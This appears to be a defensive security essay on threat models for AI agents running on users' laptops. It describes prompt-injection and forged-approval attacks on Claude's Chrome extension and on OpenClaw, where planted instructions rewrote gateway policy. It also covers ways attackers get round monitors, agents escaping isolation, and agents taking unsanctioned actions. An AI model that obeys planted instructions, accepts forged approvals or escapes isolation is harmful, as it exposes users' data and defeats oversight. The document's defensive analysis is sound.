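In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This should make it harder to open accounts in bulk, but it doesn't stop someone from using a login stolen from a customer who passed the check. By itself, it also wouldn't cover an account that a reseller opens with a cloud company such as Amazon, which sells access to Claude too. And the person who passes the check may not be the one who uses the account. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then took over their verified sessions.

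Restricted tiers give attackers more reason to steal accounts, because an account with access to a model that completes 95% of sensitive requests is worth much more to them than one limited to a model that completes 1.5%. The group that captured verified sessions also spent part of its effort trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked around thirty AI companies in about four days. It never reached the model, which suggests that access to a few closely watched models is easier to protect than millions of ordinary accounts. Anthropic warns that other groups are seeking access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

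### The employee with legitimate access

A malicious employee can misuse the access they already have, without stealing an account and possibly without attacking anything. Suppose the developer with the work laptop has accepted a job at a competitor and wants to take the customer database. The developer is allowed to read the database for work and has a genuine company AI account, and an identity check would confirm that the right person is using it. If the developer asks an agent to export the customer table and copy it to another folder, that looks like a request for a backup.

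Misuse safeguards check for signs of an attack, and this request has none. Most of the blocks in the OALABS logs came when the attacker revealed a criminal purpose, but the developer doesn't have to mention one. The formal definition of a confused deputy doesn't cover this case either, because the developer and the agent both have permission to open the data. The developer is breaking a company rule about what data may leave the company, and the provider has probably never seen that rule.

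The OALABS and Talos logs mainly cover outside attackers, so they are weak evidence of how models respond to dishonest insiders. An agent could plausibly be a great help to an insider. Many employees have access to more systems than they know how to use, and an agent could search them all for valuable data in an afternoon. Restricting employees' agents prevents some of this, but a developer with access to a database table can still copy it without an agent.

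Neither the employer nor the provider has enough information on its own to recognise the theft. The employer knows that the developer is leaving and which data is sensitive, but it does not have the requests. The provider has them but would need to know about the resignation to find them suspicious.

Verified users of restricted models can also misuse them. A tester at a security firm may be a verified member of Daybreak Red, with a contract to test one company, and use the same model to attack another. The tester's account, employer and ordinary work all look legitimate. Unlike the developer, the tester has to break in, so the second company's defences might stop the attack.

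An agent's logs might help prove what an employee did, but they can also incriminate the wrong person. The files OALABS recovered contained the website developer's harmless sessions and the attacker's break-ins in one continuous history under the same installation. The researchers could separate them because they had the whole server, with dates and traces of the compromise. An employer who saw only the account name and the requests might have blamed the developer for all of it.

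## Checks that do not depend on the user's account

The logs from the stolen Claude Code installation could incriminate the website developer because they record which installation acted but not who gave the orders. Most of a local agent's controls also don't distinguish the user from an attacker who has the user's account. A few still work against such an attacker, and James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force helps to identify them.

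### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine and concentrated on keeping outsiders away. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and write programs to take over the machine. Commercial systems could not stop such a user because their designers had planned for "a benign environment" in which violations were accidents. Their controls could contain mistakes but not attacks, and permission prompts and client-side policies today have much the same limitation.

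Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. It has three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working for a user. Anderson considered counting the operating system as part of the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Hiring people to attack the system couldn't prove it secure either, because attackers who found no flaw might have missed one.

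The reference monitor also depends on the rest of the system to identify users. Anderson assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times. This assumption fails on a developer's laptop, where even a flawless monitor that mistakes malware for the developer will let the malware do everything the developer may do.

Two questions about a control follow from this, and the answers depend on the attacker:

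1. Can the attacker rewrite the check, or get the same result without passing through it?
2. Can the attacker imitate the person who authorises the action?

A control holds against an attacker only if the attacker can neither change it nor get around it. For example, a rule in the developer's settings might forbid the agent from running `aws` commands. A hostile web page can't edit the rule or approve an exception, so the rule may hold against it. But malware running under the developer's account can delete the rule, or run `aws` directly without the agent.

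### Outside the model but still on the laptop

Most research on securing agents aims to move checks out of the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audits agent defences against Anderson's requirements and concludes that only a mechanism outside the model can resist tampering and bypass. Such a mechanism protects only the path it covers. If the monitor is itself a model, including any classifier that approves an agent's commands, an attacker can still influence it through the text in the action it judges, since the attacker may have shaped that text.

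Fokou's validator runs outside the model in a separate process, and its central rules are compiled into the program so that the agent has no rules file to edit. The default configuration let through three of the 280 attack cases and raised no false alarms, and the strictest configuration blocked every attack. These results are encouraging because Fokou assumed that the attacker already controlled the model completely. But the validator runs on the user's machine, and Fokou excludes attackers who can run code there outside the agent, so the check may not hold against malware.

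Many existing agents lack even this separation. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages. A fault in processing a message could therefore also compromise the file access check.

It is hard for a check to cover every way an agent can act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts every process that an agent starts as part of the agent, because checking the model's requests achieves little if a script it launched can bypass the check. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds that leftover credentials and direct connections to tools make a check incomplete. The cloud keys in the developer's home folder are an example of leftover credentials. Even if a monitor inspected every `aws` command the agent proposed, a test script could use the same keys through its own code.

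A check that nobody can bypass may still enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks by the principles they violated. All eleven let information reach a place it shouldn't have. Three of them also got past a check that should have covered every request, and two tampered with something the system trusted, but the other six did neither. In one of those six, Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but ran `ping` without asking. Looking up an address can itself send data to whoever runs it, so an agent following planted instructions could leak secrets through a command that seemed to send nothing.

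Often the right rule isn't known when the agent proposes an action. *Kairos* (2026) points out that authorisation may depend on where a request came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody wrote down in advance. A monitor that must decide immediately will either refuse legitimate work or allow some attacks. *Kairos* instead holds an action's effects until the monitor has decided. File changes can wait in a staging area. A message to an outsider has to be held before it is sent, because nobody can recall it. If the monitor refuses the message, it tells the agent, which would otherwise assume the message was sent.

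Holding back an agent's effects gives a check more evidence, but it delays the agent when it needs an answer from outside before it can continue. Holding them back also doesn't establish who made the request. The *Kairos* monitor runs on the host, so someone who controls the host can presumably remove it.

### OpenClaw's list of settings

An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to rewrite the checks on it. OpenClaw's agents can change the gateway's configuration through a tool reserved for the owner's sessions. To keep a manipulated model from doing damage, the developers maintained a list of settings that the tool could not change, but the list became out of date as they added settings to OpenClaw.

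The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes serious gaps in the guard. A model following planted instructions could change the operator's policy, how the gateway ran commands, where it forwarded credentials and which network proxy it used. The changes could survive a restart, so one successful injection could weaken every later session.

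Version 2026.4.23, from April, reversed the approach. Let $C$ be all the settings, $D$ the forbidden ones and $W$ the allowed ones. The set that the model could change went from

$$C \setminus D \quad \text{to} \quad C \cap W.$$

If the developers add a setting $c$ and forget to update the list, the old rule creates a vulnerability, because $c$ is not in $D$ and the model can therefore change it. Under the new rule, the model can't change $c$ until someone adds it to $W$, which is at worst an inconvenience. The short list also comes closer to Anderson's third requirement, since a reviewer can read all of it without knowing every setting in OpenClaw.

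The model can still change a few prompt and model settings. It can also change whether it responds in a chat only when someone mentions it. A bad prompt change could alter the agent's behaviour, but that is much less dangerous than a change to the operator's policy.

OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw as high severity even though only the owner's sessions could reach the tool. They trust the owner but not the model that acts for the owner, and this guard separated the two. Tools that treat everything in the user's session as what the user wants cannot make that distinction.

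The new allowlist covers only edits made through the tool. Malware running under the owner's account can edit the settings file directly. The agent may be able to do the same, because OpenClaw by default runs shell commands on the host without a sandbox. The allowlist needs to be combined with some form of isolation, or the model can still reach the file another way.

### How a program imitates a click

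A permission prompt is supposed to show that a person agreed, but the software receives only an event, such as a button click, which a program can also produce. Anthropic's Chrome extension, which lets Claude read pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts, had two problems of this kind in 2026.

LayerX found the earlier flaw, which became known as ClaudeBleed, and reported it to Anthropic on April 27. Claude's extension accepted messages from the claude.ai website without checking which program had sent them. Other browser extensions can run code inside a web page, so one with no special permissions could give Claude orders under the website's name. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX found that the rogue extension could provide it by repeating a general statement of agreement until Claude went ahead. This worked because Claude didn't firmly connect the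 agreement to a particular action.

Some requests still failed, such as sharing a company's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX then changed the page's wording so that the share button seemed harmless, and told Claude to click it. Claude's judgement didn't help because the attacker controlled what Claude saw. If the company had turned off outside sharing in Google Drive itself, the button's label would have made no difference.

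Anthropic's first fix, on May 6, added an approval step in a side panel that other extensions couldn't click. LayerX got around it by starting Claude's panel in the mode where Claude acts without asking for approval. Anthropic also limited the website to requesting nine fixed tasks, which was an improvement because a rogue extension could no longer write its own instructions.

Manifold Security, another security company, then found that a rogue extension could still start those nine tasks with a forged click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Browsers flag whether each click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check the flag. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that it accepted scripted clicks.

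If the user's settings required Claude to ask before acting, the forged click opened the task, but a person still had to approve it. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this case. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and the score rose to 9.6. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject scripted clicks. It had reported the flaw on May 21, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. As of July 14, after eight more releases, Anthropic had not patched the flaw.

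Anthropic made automatic approval the default when it moved the extension from beta to general availability in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. With the added safeguards, no attacks hidden in web content succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Without them, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded.

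Those tests start from a genuine request and then try to divert Claude from it, whereas a forged click creates the request itself. If someone forges a request to read the user's mail, reading the mail matches the request, so the classifier would probably allow it. The announcement doesn't mention the forged click, but if the flaw still existed in August, automatic approval would have removed the prompt that the attack would otherwise have had to get past.

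Checking the browser's flag would stop a rogue extension that forges clicks with an ordinary script. It would do less against malware on the laptop, which can control the mouse through the operating system and produce clicks that look real to the browser. Other vendors' products have similar problems with extensions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to hijack the AI features of five products, and in some demonstrations could reach files.

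### Approvals that are harder to forge

LayerX recommends tying each approval to one specific action and making it impossible to use twice. A digital signature can do both. Let $a$ be the exact action, including its target and any data it will send, $n$ a number that is never reused, and $t$ an expiry time. The person's approving device, which holds a secret key $k$, produces

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(a, n, t).$$

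A service that receives a request for action $a'$ carries it out only if the signature is valid, $a' = a$, $n$ is new and $t$ has not passed. Approval of one email then can't authorise a different email, and the same approval can't be used twice. $a$ also has to include the contents of any script it names, to avoid the gap in Codex's hook review.

The signature's security depends on how well $k$ is protected, because malware can use a key stored under the developer's account to sign anything. The service that checks the signature also has to run where the attacker can't tamper with it. Malware can replace a harness that does the checking, but it can't replace a check on the cloud provider's servers.

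| How the person approves | Can malware on the laptop imitate it? | What a deceived person may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's window | Yes | Approve without reading |
| Password typed on the laptop | Yes, once it has recorded the password | Type it into a false prompt |
| Prompt on a phone | Not from the laptop alone, if only the phone can approve | Approve a request that someone else started |
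| Hardware key, a small device that signs after a touch | Not without a touch | Touch it for one request while malware submits another |
| Device with its own screen that shows and signs the action | No, if it controls only the laptop | Approve an accurately described action that is harmful |

A second device helps only if it has something that the attacker lacks. An ordinary claude.ai login was enough to use Claude Dispatch, so Dispatch did not provide a separate channel. In Weizman's test, Claude hesitated before installing an unfamiliar package, then continued after receiving reassurance in the user's name through the same channel. An employee who signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop could therefore expose the company's code to an infected browser at home.

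Most hardware keys have no screen, so someone who expects to touch the key to log in can't see that the signature will be used to delete a server. A device that displays the action solves this problem, but a developer can still unknowingly approve something harmful. Suppose the agent asks the developer to approve a package with a familiar name, and the latest version contains malware. The device shows the correct name and version, and the developer approves. The signature proves only that the developer agreed to that package.

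Stronger approval also doesn't stop an attacker who is the approver, such as the departing developer who wants the customer database. To prevent that, a company needs a second person to approve the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes rules for the approval, evidence and policy that a high-risk action should require. It assumes that the verifier is protected and that there is no other way to perform the action, and each installation has to ensure both.

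Users are unlikely to approve actions on a second device dozens of times during one bug fix. They already approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts, and approving the slower ones could become just as automatic. It makes sense to reserve second-device approval for a few actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as changing the servers that customers use.

### Four ways to isolate an agent

Isolation moves either the agent or the things worth stealing behind a barrier. It can protect the laptop from the agent or the agent from the laptop, but most arrangements are much better at protecting the laptop.

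| Arrangement | Attacker it can stop | What stays exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox under the developer's account | Planted instructions and hostile code that the agent runs inside it | Whatever the sandbox may read or contact; its settings, to malware outside it | Little setup, but some commands need exceptions |
| Separate operating-system account for the agent | The same, plus ordinary malware under the developer's account that tries to copy the agent's keys | Shared folders, and any channel through which the developer's account gives orders | File permissions to manage and tools to log in again |
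| Virtual machine on the laptop | Hostile code that takes over the agent's whole operating system | Anything shared with the virtual machine; the virtual machine itself, to malware on the laptop | Memory, disk space and a second system to update |
| Remote session | Hostile code that would otherwise reach the laptop; malware looking there for keys held remotely | Code and data sent to the session; whatever the laptop's login can order | Less access to local files and tools, and reliance on whoever runs the servers |

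A sandbox running under the developer's account takes the least effort of these checks and can save time, since Anthropic presents Claude Code's sandbox as a way to reduce permission prompts. The operating system enforces the limits, so code inside the sandbox can't simply turn them off. But malware outside it can change the settings before the next session or start the agent without a sandbox.

If the agent runs under a separate account, the operating system can distinguish it from the developer. The agent can't open the developer's private files, provided the permissions on the home folder keep other accounts out, and malware running under the developer's account can't open the agent's. But if the developer, for convenience, sets up a command that switches to the agent's account without a password, malware can use that command too. The malware may not need the command, because it can send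 the agent requests through whatever channel the developer uses.

The project folder is another weak point because both accounts need access to it. An agent misled by a hostile page could leave a script there, and if the developer ran it, the script would have the developer's permissions. A virtual machine with a shared folder has the same problem.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Even with full administrator rights inside it, hostile code must still find a flaw in the software that separates it from the laptop to reach the laptop itself. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts and making tool calls, especially when the agent deals with outside web services. They suit a developer inspecting a stranger's project, as long as the virtual machine has no valuable keys. They protect keys poorly from malware on the laptop, because the virtual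 machine's disk is a file that the developer's account can normally read.

Remote sessions protect credentials better. In a cloud session that Anthropic hosts, Claude Code runs in its own virtual machine, with limited network access by default. The user's GitHub credential never enters that machine. The session holds its own short-lived credential, and a proxy (a server that passes requests along) outside the machine adds the GitHub credential to requests. Hostile code in the session could upload a change through the proxy, but it couldn't steal the GitHub credential for later use. Anthropic deletes the machine after a period of inactivity, so a backdoor left in it wouldn't last.

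A thief with the laptop's Claude login might still open a session and give it instructions. The company also has to be willing to send its code to Anthropic. The company can run cloud sessions on its own servers instead, but then it is responsible for isolation, network access and GitHub credentials.

Remote Control runs the agent on the developer's machine, with no cloud machine or sandbox. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for the connection, each with a narrow purpose, so a thief gains less by copying one. These credentials don't limit what the agent can do once it receives an instruction.

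None of these barriers is perfect. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Two isolated machines that use the same package store or message service are still connected through it, and somebody needs to guard that connection.

### Keeping authority off the laptop

Malware can copy a credential stored on the laptop, and no check on the laptop can take the copy back. A company can limit how long the copy works by making the credential expire. If a credential lasts for time $\tau$ and a thief copies it at age $s$, the thief has at most $\tau - s$ left to use it. The credential that led to the Miasma worm sat in stolen data for seven weeks before anyone used it. A one-hour credential would have expired by then.

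Expiry works against a thief who takes the credential elsewhere. Malware on the laptop can keep requesting new ones, as the developer's tools do, unless renewal requires something like a touch on a hardware key. The login that obtains the short-lived credentials also has to be hard to copy, or a thief can steal that instead. Short lifetimes also mean that a long task can fail halfway through if the service that issues credentials is unavailable.

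A company can go further and give the agent no lasting authority over its servers. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a broker between agents and a cloud provider. The agent proposes a change, and the broker carries it out only if a certificate authorizes it. The cloud services reject any change that arrives without the broker's credentials, so the developer's laptop no longer holds a key that can alter the servers. Malware could still propose a change in the developer's name, but the change would have to satisfy the broker's rules.

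The broker's guarantee covers only changes, so the database needs its own limits on reading to protect the customer table from being copied. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments and other financial actions. The system can give an agent's proposal temporary authorisation for one exact action. It links that authorisation to evidence of what happened afterwards, so an auditor can compare the two.

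#### Limits that the receiving service sets

A service that receives the agent's requests can refuse some of them, no matter who sent them. In cloud sessions, GitHub decides which branches (separate lines of work in a project) the agent may update. Anthropic's proxy adds a few fixed limits, such as rejecting requests to delete a branch. These rules hold even if an attacker completely controls the session, because neither GitHub nor the proxy runs inside it.

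These checks have to apply to the account that the agent uses. Anthropic warns that a branch rule doesn't stop a session if the connected GitHub access can bypass it. A project administrator who connects a personal account may therefore give the agent an exemption meant for emergencies. An account with fewer rights would be safer.

Anderson also thought that a database system on the computers of 1972 could be reasonably secure if it only answered queries, checked every query, and did not let users write general programs. Similarly, the developer's agent could use a small service that looks up one customer at a time, instead of a database key and a shell. Anderson warned that a backdoor in the underlying software would defeat such a system. This is still a risk for the agent's service.

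Limits like this are among the few controls that affect the departing developer. If the database releases no more than a hundred customer records a day without a second employee's approval, the developer can't take the whole table in an afternoon, with or without an agent. A patient developer could still copy a hundred records every day. A lower limit would slow the copying further but also get in the way of honest colleagues, so the company has to know how many records ordinary work requires.

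#### Network rules

A network rule can stop data from leaving even when the agent, or malware posing as its user, has already read it. The rule has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. A firewall on the laptop might work against programs without administrator rights. A company gateway works even against someone who fully controls the laptop, but only while the laptop's traffic has to pass through it.

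*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes what such rules can and can't cover. Its enforcement system, SoundGate, has to approve an agent's effects before they leave the agent's tools. One version uses the Linux kernel to intercept the four kinds of network call the researchers identified and lets them reach only the gate, which closes the agent's direct routes to the network. It doesn't cover cases where a tool writes data to a shared folder or passes it to another program on the same machine, and another program then sends it. On the laptop, the developer's email program or file-synchronisation tool could do this even if it had no flaws.

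Even a complete rule has to allow the addresses that people need for work. If the developer is allowed to upload code to GitHub, a thief may be able to upload stolen data to a different GitHub account, since both accounts use the same address. Stopping that requires a gateway that can identify which account receives the data, which usually means decrypting employees' traffic. Some companies will accept that loss of privacy, but decrypting traffic would be hard to justify on an employee's own computer.

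#### Logs stored elsewhere

Logs help people discover an attack and work out what to repair, though they don't prevent it. An intruder with the user's account can edit or delete the agent's log on the laptop. If the laptop sends each entry to a server that allows new entries but not changes to old ones, the intruder can't erase the entries that have already arrived.

The intruder can stop the program that sends log entries from the laptop, or make it send false ones. A sudden silence is useful evidence if someone notices it, but false entries are harder to spot because they come from the right machine under the right account. Records made by the service that receives a request are more reliable because they don't depend on what the laptop reports. The cloud provider's log shows that a key was used to delete a server, and GitHub's shows which account uploaded a change. Anthropic likewise logs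 all operations in cloud sessions.

Comparing two sources can reveal more than either one alone. Suppose the cloud provider recorded a hundred requests with the developer's key during a morning when the agent's log shows none. The developer may have made them by hand, or someone else may have used the key. The company can then investigate who made the requests instead of assuming from the account name that it was the developer.

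Detailed logs are also worth stealing because they can contain credentials, as Cursor's old agent traces did. A company that copies every prompt and tool result to a central server may collect passwords and customer data from all its developers in one place. It can avoid much of that by recording only which actions the agent took, under which approval and on which machine, and by removing secrets before an entry leaves the laptop. Investigators then lose some context, including the conversation that might show whether a person or a hostile file prompted the action.

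## Writing a threat model that covers the user

Writing a threat model makes a company decide which attackers its security measures should stop. Without one, it could move its logs off the laptop, isolate its agents and shorten the life of its keys without ever deciding this. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, borrows four questions for the task: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. For an agent on someone's own computer, the answer to the second question needs to cover who might be giving the orders, as well as hostile web pages and packages.

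### The procedure

1. Name what needs protecting and whose it is.
2. List every person and program that can act as the user.
3. Record what each of them can read, change and approve.
4. Place each control, and note who can change it or get around it.
5. Write down what remains unprotected and who will deal with it.

The list of assets should include things that belong to third parties. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) divides agent security into protecting the agent, protecting what the user has entrusted to it, and protecting third parties from malicious agents. A list meant to protect the user can easily omit the third parties.

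| Asset on or near the laptop | Whose it is | Who else suffers if it is lost or misused |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys | The company | Customers who use the servers |
| Customer table | The company, which holds it on its customers' behalf | The customers it describes |
| Private photographs and tax records | The developer | The developer's family |
| AI account | The company | Colleagues, if the provider bans the account |
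| Other organisations' servers | Strangers | Those organisations' own customers |

The list should also include connected accounts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk non-profit, told the US standards agency NIST that compromising an agent amounts to compromising every account whose credentials it holds. If the developer later connects a mailbox, the list needs a new row.

To find out who can act as the user, the company can start with the four roles that "user" covers: the person at the keyboard, the operating-system account, the AI provider's customer and the machine's owner. It writes down who holds each role today and who could take it over. A thief with only a stolen AI login takes over the customer's role and may never touch the laptop. Malware takes over the operating-system account and can usually use the AI login as well.

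Most people remember to record what an attacker can read and change, but approvals are easier to forget. Let $E_i$ be everything that attacker $i$ can edit, and $G_i$ every approval that attacker $i$ can give or fake. Suppose control $c$ depends on a set of programs and settings $K_c$, and approval $g_c$ overrides it. The control can stop the attacker only if

$$K_c \cap E_i = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad g_c \notin G_i,$$

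and only if the attacker has no other route to the asset. Suppose a rule in the developer's settings makes the agent ask before it runs an `aws` command. The first condition fails against malware, which can edit the file, and the second fails against a colleague at the unlocked laptop, who can click "Yes". A hostile test script may meet both conditions and still use the cloud keys without the agent.

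### The laptop, attacker by attacker

The table below applies the procedure to the work laptop, assuming that the developer has no administrator rights and that the company delivers managed settings through device management. The separate machine holds only the keys that one task or one person needs. The receiving service is the cloud provider, which releases at most a hundred customer records per person per day and requires a second person to approve server changes.

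"Stops" means the attacker would need another flaw or somebody else's help. "Limits" means the control closes some routes or reduces the damage. These are judgements based on how the controls work and on incidents such as Nx and Miasma, and some would change in a different setup.

| Attacker | Permission prompt | Same-account sandbox | Separate machine | Managed settings | Provider monitoring | Limits at the receiving service |
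|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile project | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Malware without administrator rights | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Malware with administrator rights | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Limits | Limits |
| Colleague in a shared channel | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | Does not address | Limits |
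| Employee resisting policy | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Limits | Does not address | Stops |
| Hostile administrator | Limits | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Limits |
| Malicious account holder | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Limits |

Running the agent on a separate machine protects against a hostile project as long as that machine holds nothing worth stealing. The protection ends when the developer copies a cloud key onto it to save time. If the developer's laptop has malware, using a separate machine only limits the damage, because the malware can still send commands to the remote agent.

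Gaining administrator rights helps the malware in only one column, by letting it rewrite the managed settings. It could already get past the prompt and the sandbox without those rights. Taking administrator rights away from developers is still worthwhile, as the Cursor backdoor's failures showed, but the company shouldn't expect this to protect the agent.

The colleague in the table can only send messages, so a separate agent with its own credentials solves the problem. A colleague at the user's unlocked laptop can do nearly everything that malware without administrator rights can, and so belongs in the row for that malware. The best control against this attacker is an automatic screen lock, which the table leaves out.

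An employee who resists policy usually wants convenience. If the rule concerns the company's servers, the cloud provider can enforce it whichever program the employee uses. The provider can't enforce a rule about which AI tool to use, because a valid request looks the same from any tool. The departing developer who wants the customer table is harder to stop, because the daily cap only slows the theft.

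Managed settings do not protect against a hostile administrator, because the administrator controls them. Limits at the cloud provider help only if someone else controls those. The employee's best protection is to keep private files on a different computer.

Only the limits in the last column have some effect on every attacker, so a company with little time should begin there. But these limits protect only the services that enforce them. A rule at the cloud provider won't protect tax records on the laptop's disk, and a daily cap doesn't help with records an attacker has already copied.

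### A hobbyist, a company and an AI provider

A hobbyist with one computer usually holds all four of the user's roles, so the table doesn't need rows for the employee and the administrator. The remaining dangers are mostly hostile projects and malware. Running strangers' code in a virtual machine prevents much of the harm from hostile projects. To limit the harm from malware, the hobbyist can avoid leaving long-lived keys on the machine and set spending limits with any service that offers them. A family member or partner may replace the colleague in the table, and that person may have bought the computer or know its password. The hobbyist then needs a different plan, because a warning sent to the account holder could reach the wrong person.

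A company needs the whole table, and it should use the employee's rows to consider threats both from and to the employee. The employee may break the company's rules, and the company, or an intruder in its admin console, may run commands on the employee's machine. A threat model written only by the IT department is likely to cover only the first threat. Asking a few employees what they keep on their laptops would help.

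For an AI provider, the most important attackers are the malicious account holder and the thief with someone else's login. The provider can't tell who is using the laptop, and everything it receives from the laptop could come from modified software. It should therefore treat a login as evidence of which customer is paying and look for other evidence of who is typing. When it finds an attack, it could cancel the current sessions and keys before deciding whether to ban the customer, who may also be a victim. A provider that makes the harness is also responsible for its defaults, which hobbyists and many companies will never change.

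### Who is responsible for what is out of scope

A vendor that calls an attack "out of scope" tells researchers it will reject reports of that attack, but customers need to know who will deal with it instead. When nobody settles this, according to Pelaseyed, agent vendors assume that package registries are safe, registries assume that developers know what they are installing, and developers assume that the AI knows what it is doing. Each assumption sounds reasonable to the party making it, but together they let a malicious package through.

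*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, calls securing agents a shared responsibility. That phrase can leave no one responsible. More usefully, the paper recommends writing guidance for each party about the layers that party directly controls. The same approach would improve the exclusions in vendors' policies.

| Attack usually left out | How a policy could divide the work |
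|---|---|
| Malware under the user's account | The agent can't protect keys on an infected laptop. The company's IT team keeps lasting keys off laptops and deals with infections. |
| MCP servers that the user adds | The user chooses the servers. The vendor fixes its own errors in handling what they send, and asks before data from one tool can lead to a command in another. |
| Files in a trusted folder | The user answers for the files present when granting trust. The vendor asks again if a file that can start programs changes. |
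| Employees who bypass the policy | The vendor applies the policy in its own unmodified software. The employer enforces anything essential on its servers. |

Naming a responsible party helps only if that party can do the job and knows it has it. The security tool grith names the kernel, which is poorly suited to the job. In its reply about the calendar attack, Anthropic named the users, but nobody had asked them about the combination of tools.

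OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that whoever accepts and commits AI-written code is responsible for it, and that "the AI wrote it" is no excuse. This is fair for code the developer had a chance to review, but it wouldn't be for a hook that ran before the first prompt, because the developer had nothing to review.

### What official guidance covers

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, contains the clearest official warning about users. In one example, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can patch company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group that holds such privileges.

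This insider has fewer rights than the agent, so checking the requester's permissions would prevent the attack. On the developer's laptop, the user and the agent share an account, so the same check would pass. Some of the agencies' other advice applies better to the laptop. They want agents to have no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges, and they want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a human must approve an action. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The example company goes against this advice by letting an agent run on a laptop that holds the keys to its customers' servers.

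The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A company's server could then reject a harness that malware had replaced. OWASP cautioned in December 2025 that no such mechanism yet existed for language models. Even a working one would verify only the software that sent a request, not the person who typed it.

OWASP is less consistent about the user. *Agentic AI* advises checking that whoever submits a prompt has authority for the requested action. It also describes an attacker who acts under someone else's identity so that person takes the blame, as could have happened to the website developer in the OALABS case. But in its worked example of an office assistant, most of the attacks begin with planted instructions, and the user is the victim.

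The OWASP cheat sheet is specifically about coding agents, so it comes closest to covering an agent on a laptop. It lists repository content, MCP servers, instruction files, the agent and automated build agents as threat actors and attack surfaces. Its diagram shows the developer as the person who grants permissions and approves actions. Neither the list nor the diagram accounts for a colleague at the keyboard or malware answering the prompts. The omission matters because coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The cheat sheet's practical advice is better than its threat list. It tells developers to give agents short-lived credentials for one task and to keep the agents away from production keys, which also leaves less for malware to steal.

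NIST has less to offer so far. It plans sets of security controls, called overlays, for single agents and for groups of agents. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposed, and the draft it offered for download covered predictive AI. The project's name follows a September executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's stated aim is to protect information and users, but it isn't yet clear whether the agent overlays will also protect other people from users.

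Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice includes making each action attributable to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. On a laptop, software can attribute an action to the developer's account, but connecting the account to a person requires other evidence.

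Readers should also check whether a document uses "insider" to mean a person or an agent. The Future of Life Institute uses "synthetic insider threat" for an agent that has legitimate access and pursues its own aims, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. A company could follow such advice carefully and still have no plan for a dishonest employee whose agent follows instructions.

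The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to build their threat models from lists such as OWASP's, though it concedes that existing lists may miss some attacks specific to agents. If a team copies a list that has no row for the user, its threat model will probably lack one too.

### What it costs to distrust users

Treating users as possible attackers means monitoring them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring user prompts along with the agent's tool calls, memory and reasoning. This exposes little about anyone's private life if the agent approves invoices, but a developer's prompts may mention a medical appointment or a quarrel with a manager, and a hobbyist's may be about anything. Heavy monitoring can also backfire if employees move their work to personal accounts, which the company cannot monitor.

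The second drawback is that safeguards block legitimate work, as OALABS and the staff at Hugging Face found. Both had an urgent reason to handle malicious material, so their requests resembled an attacker's.

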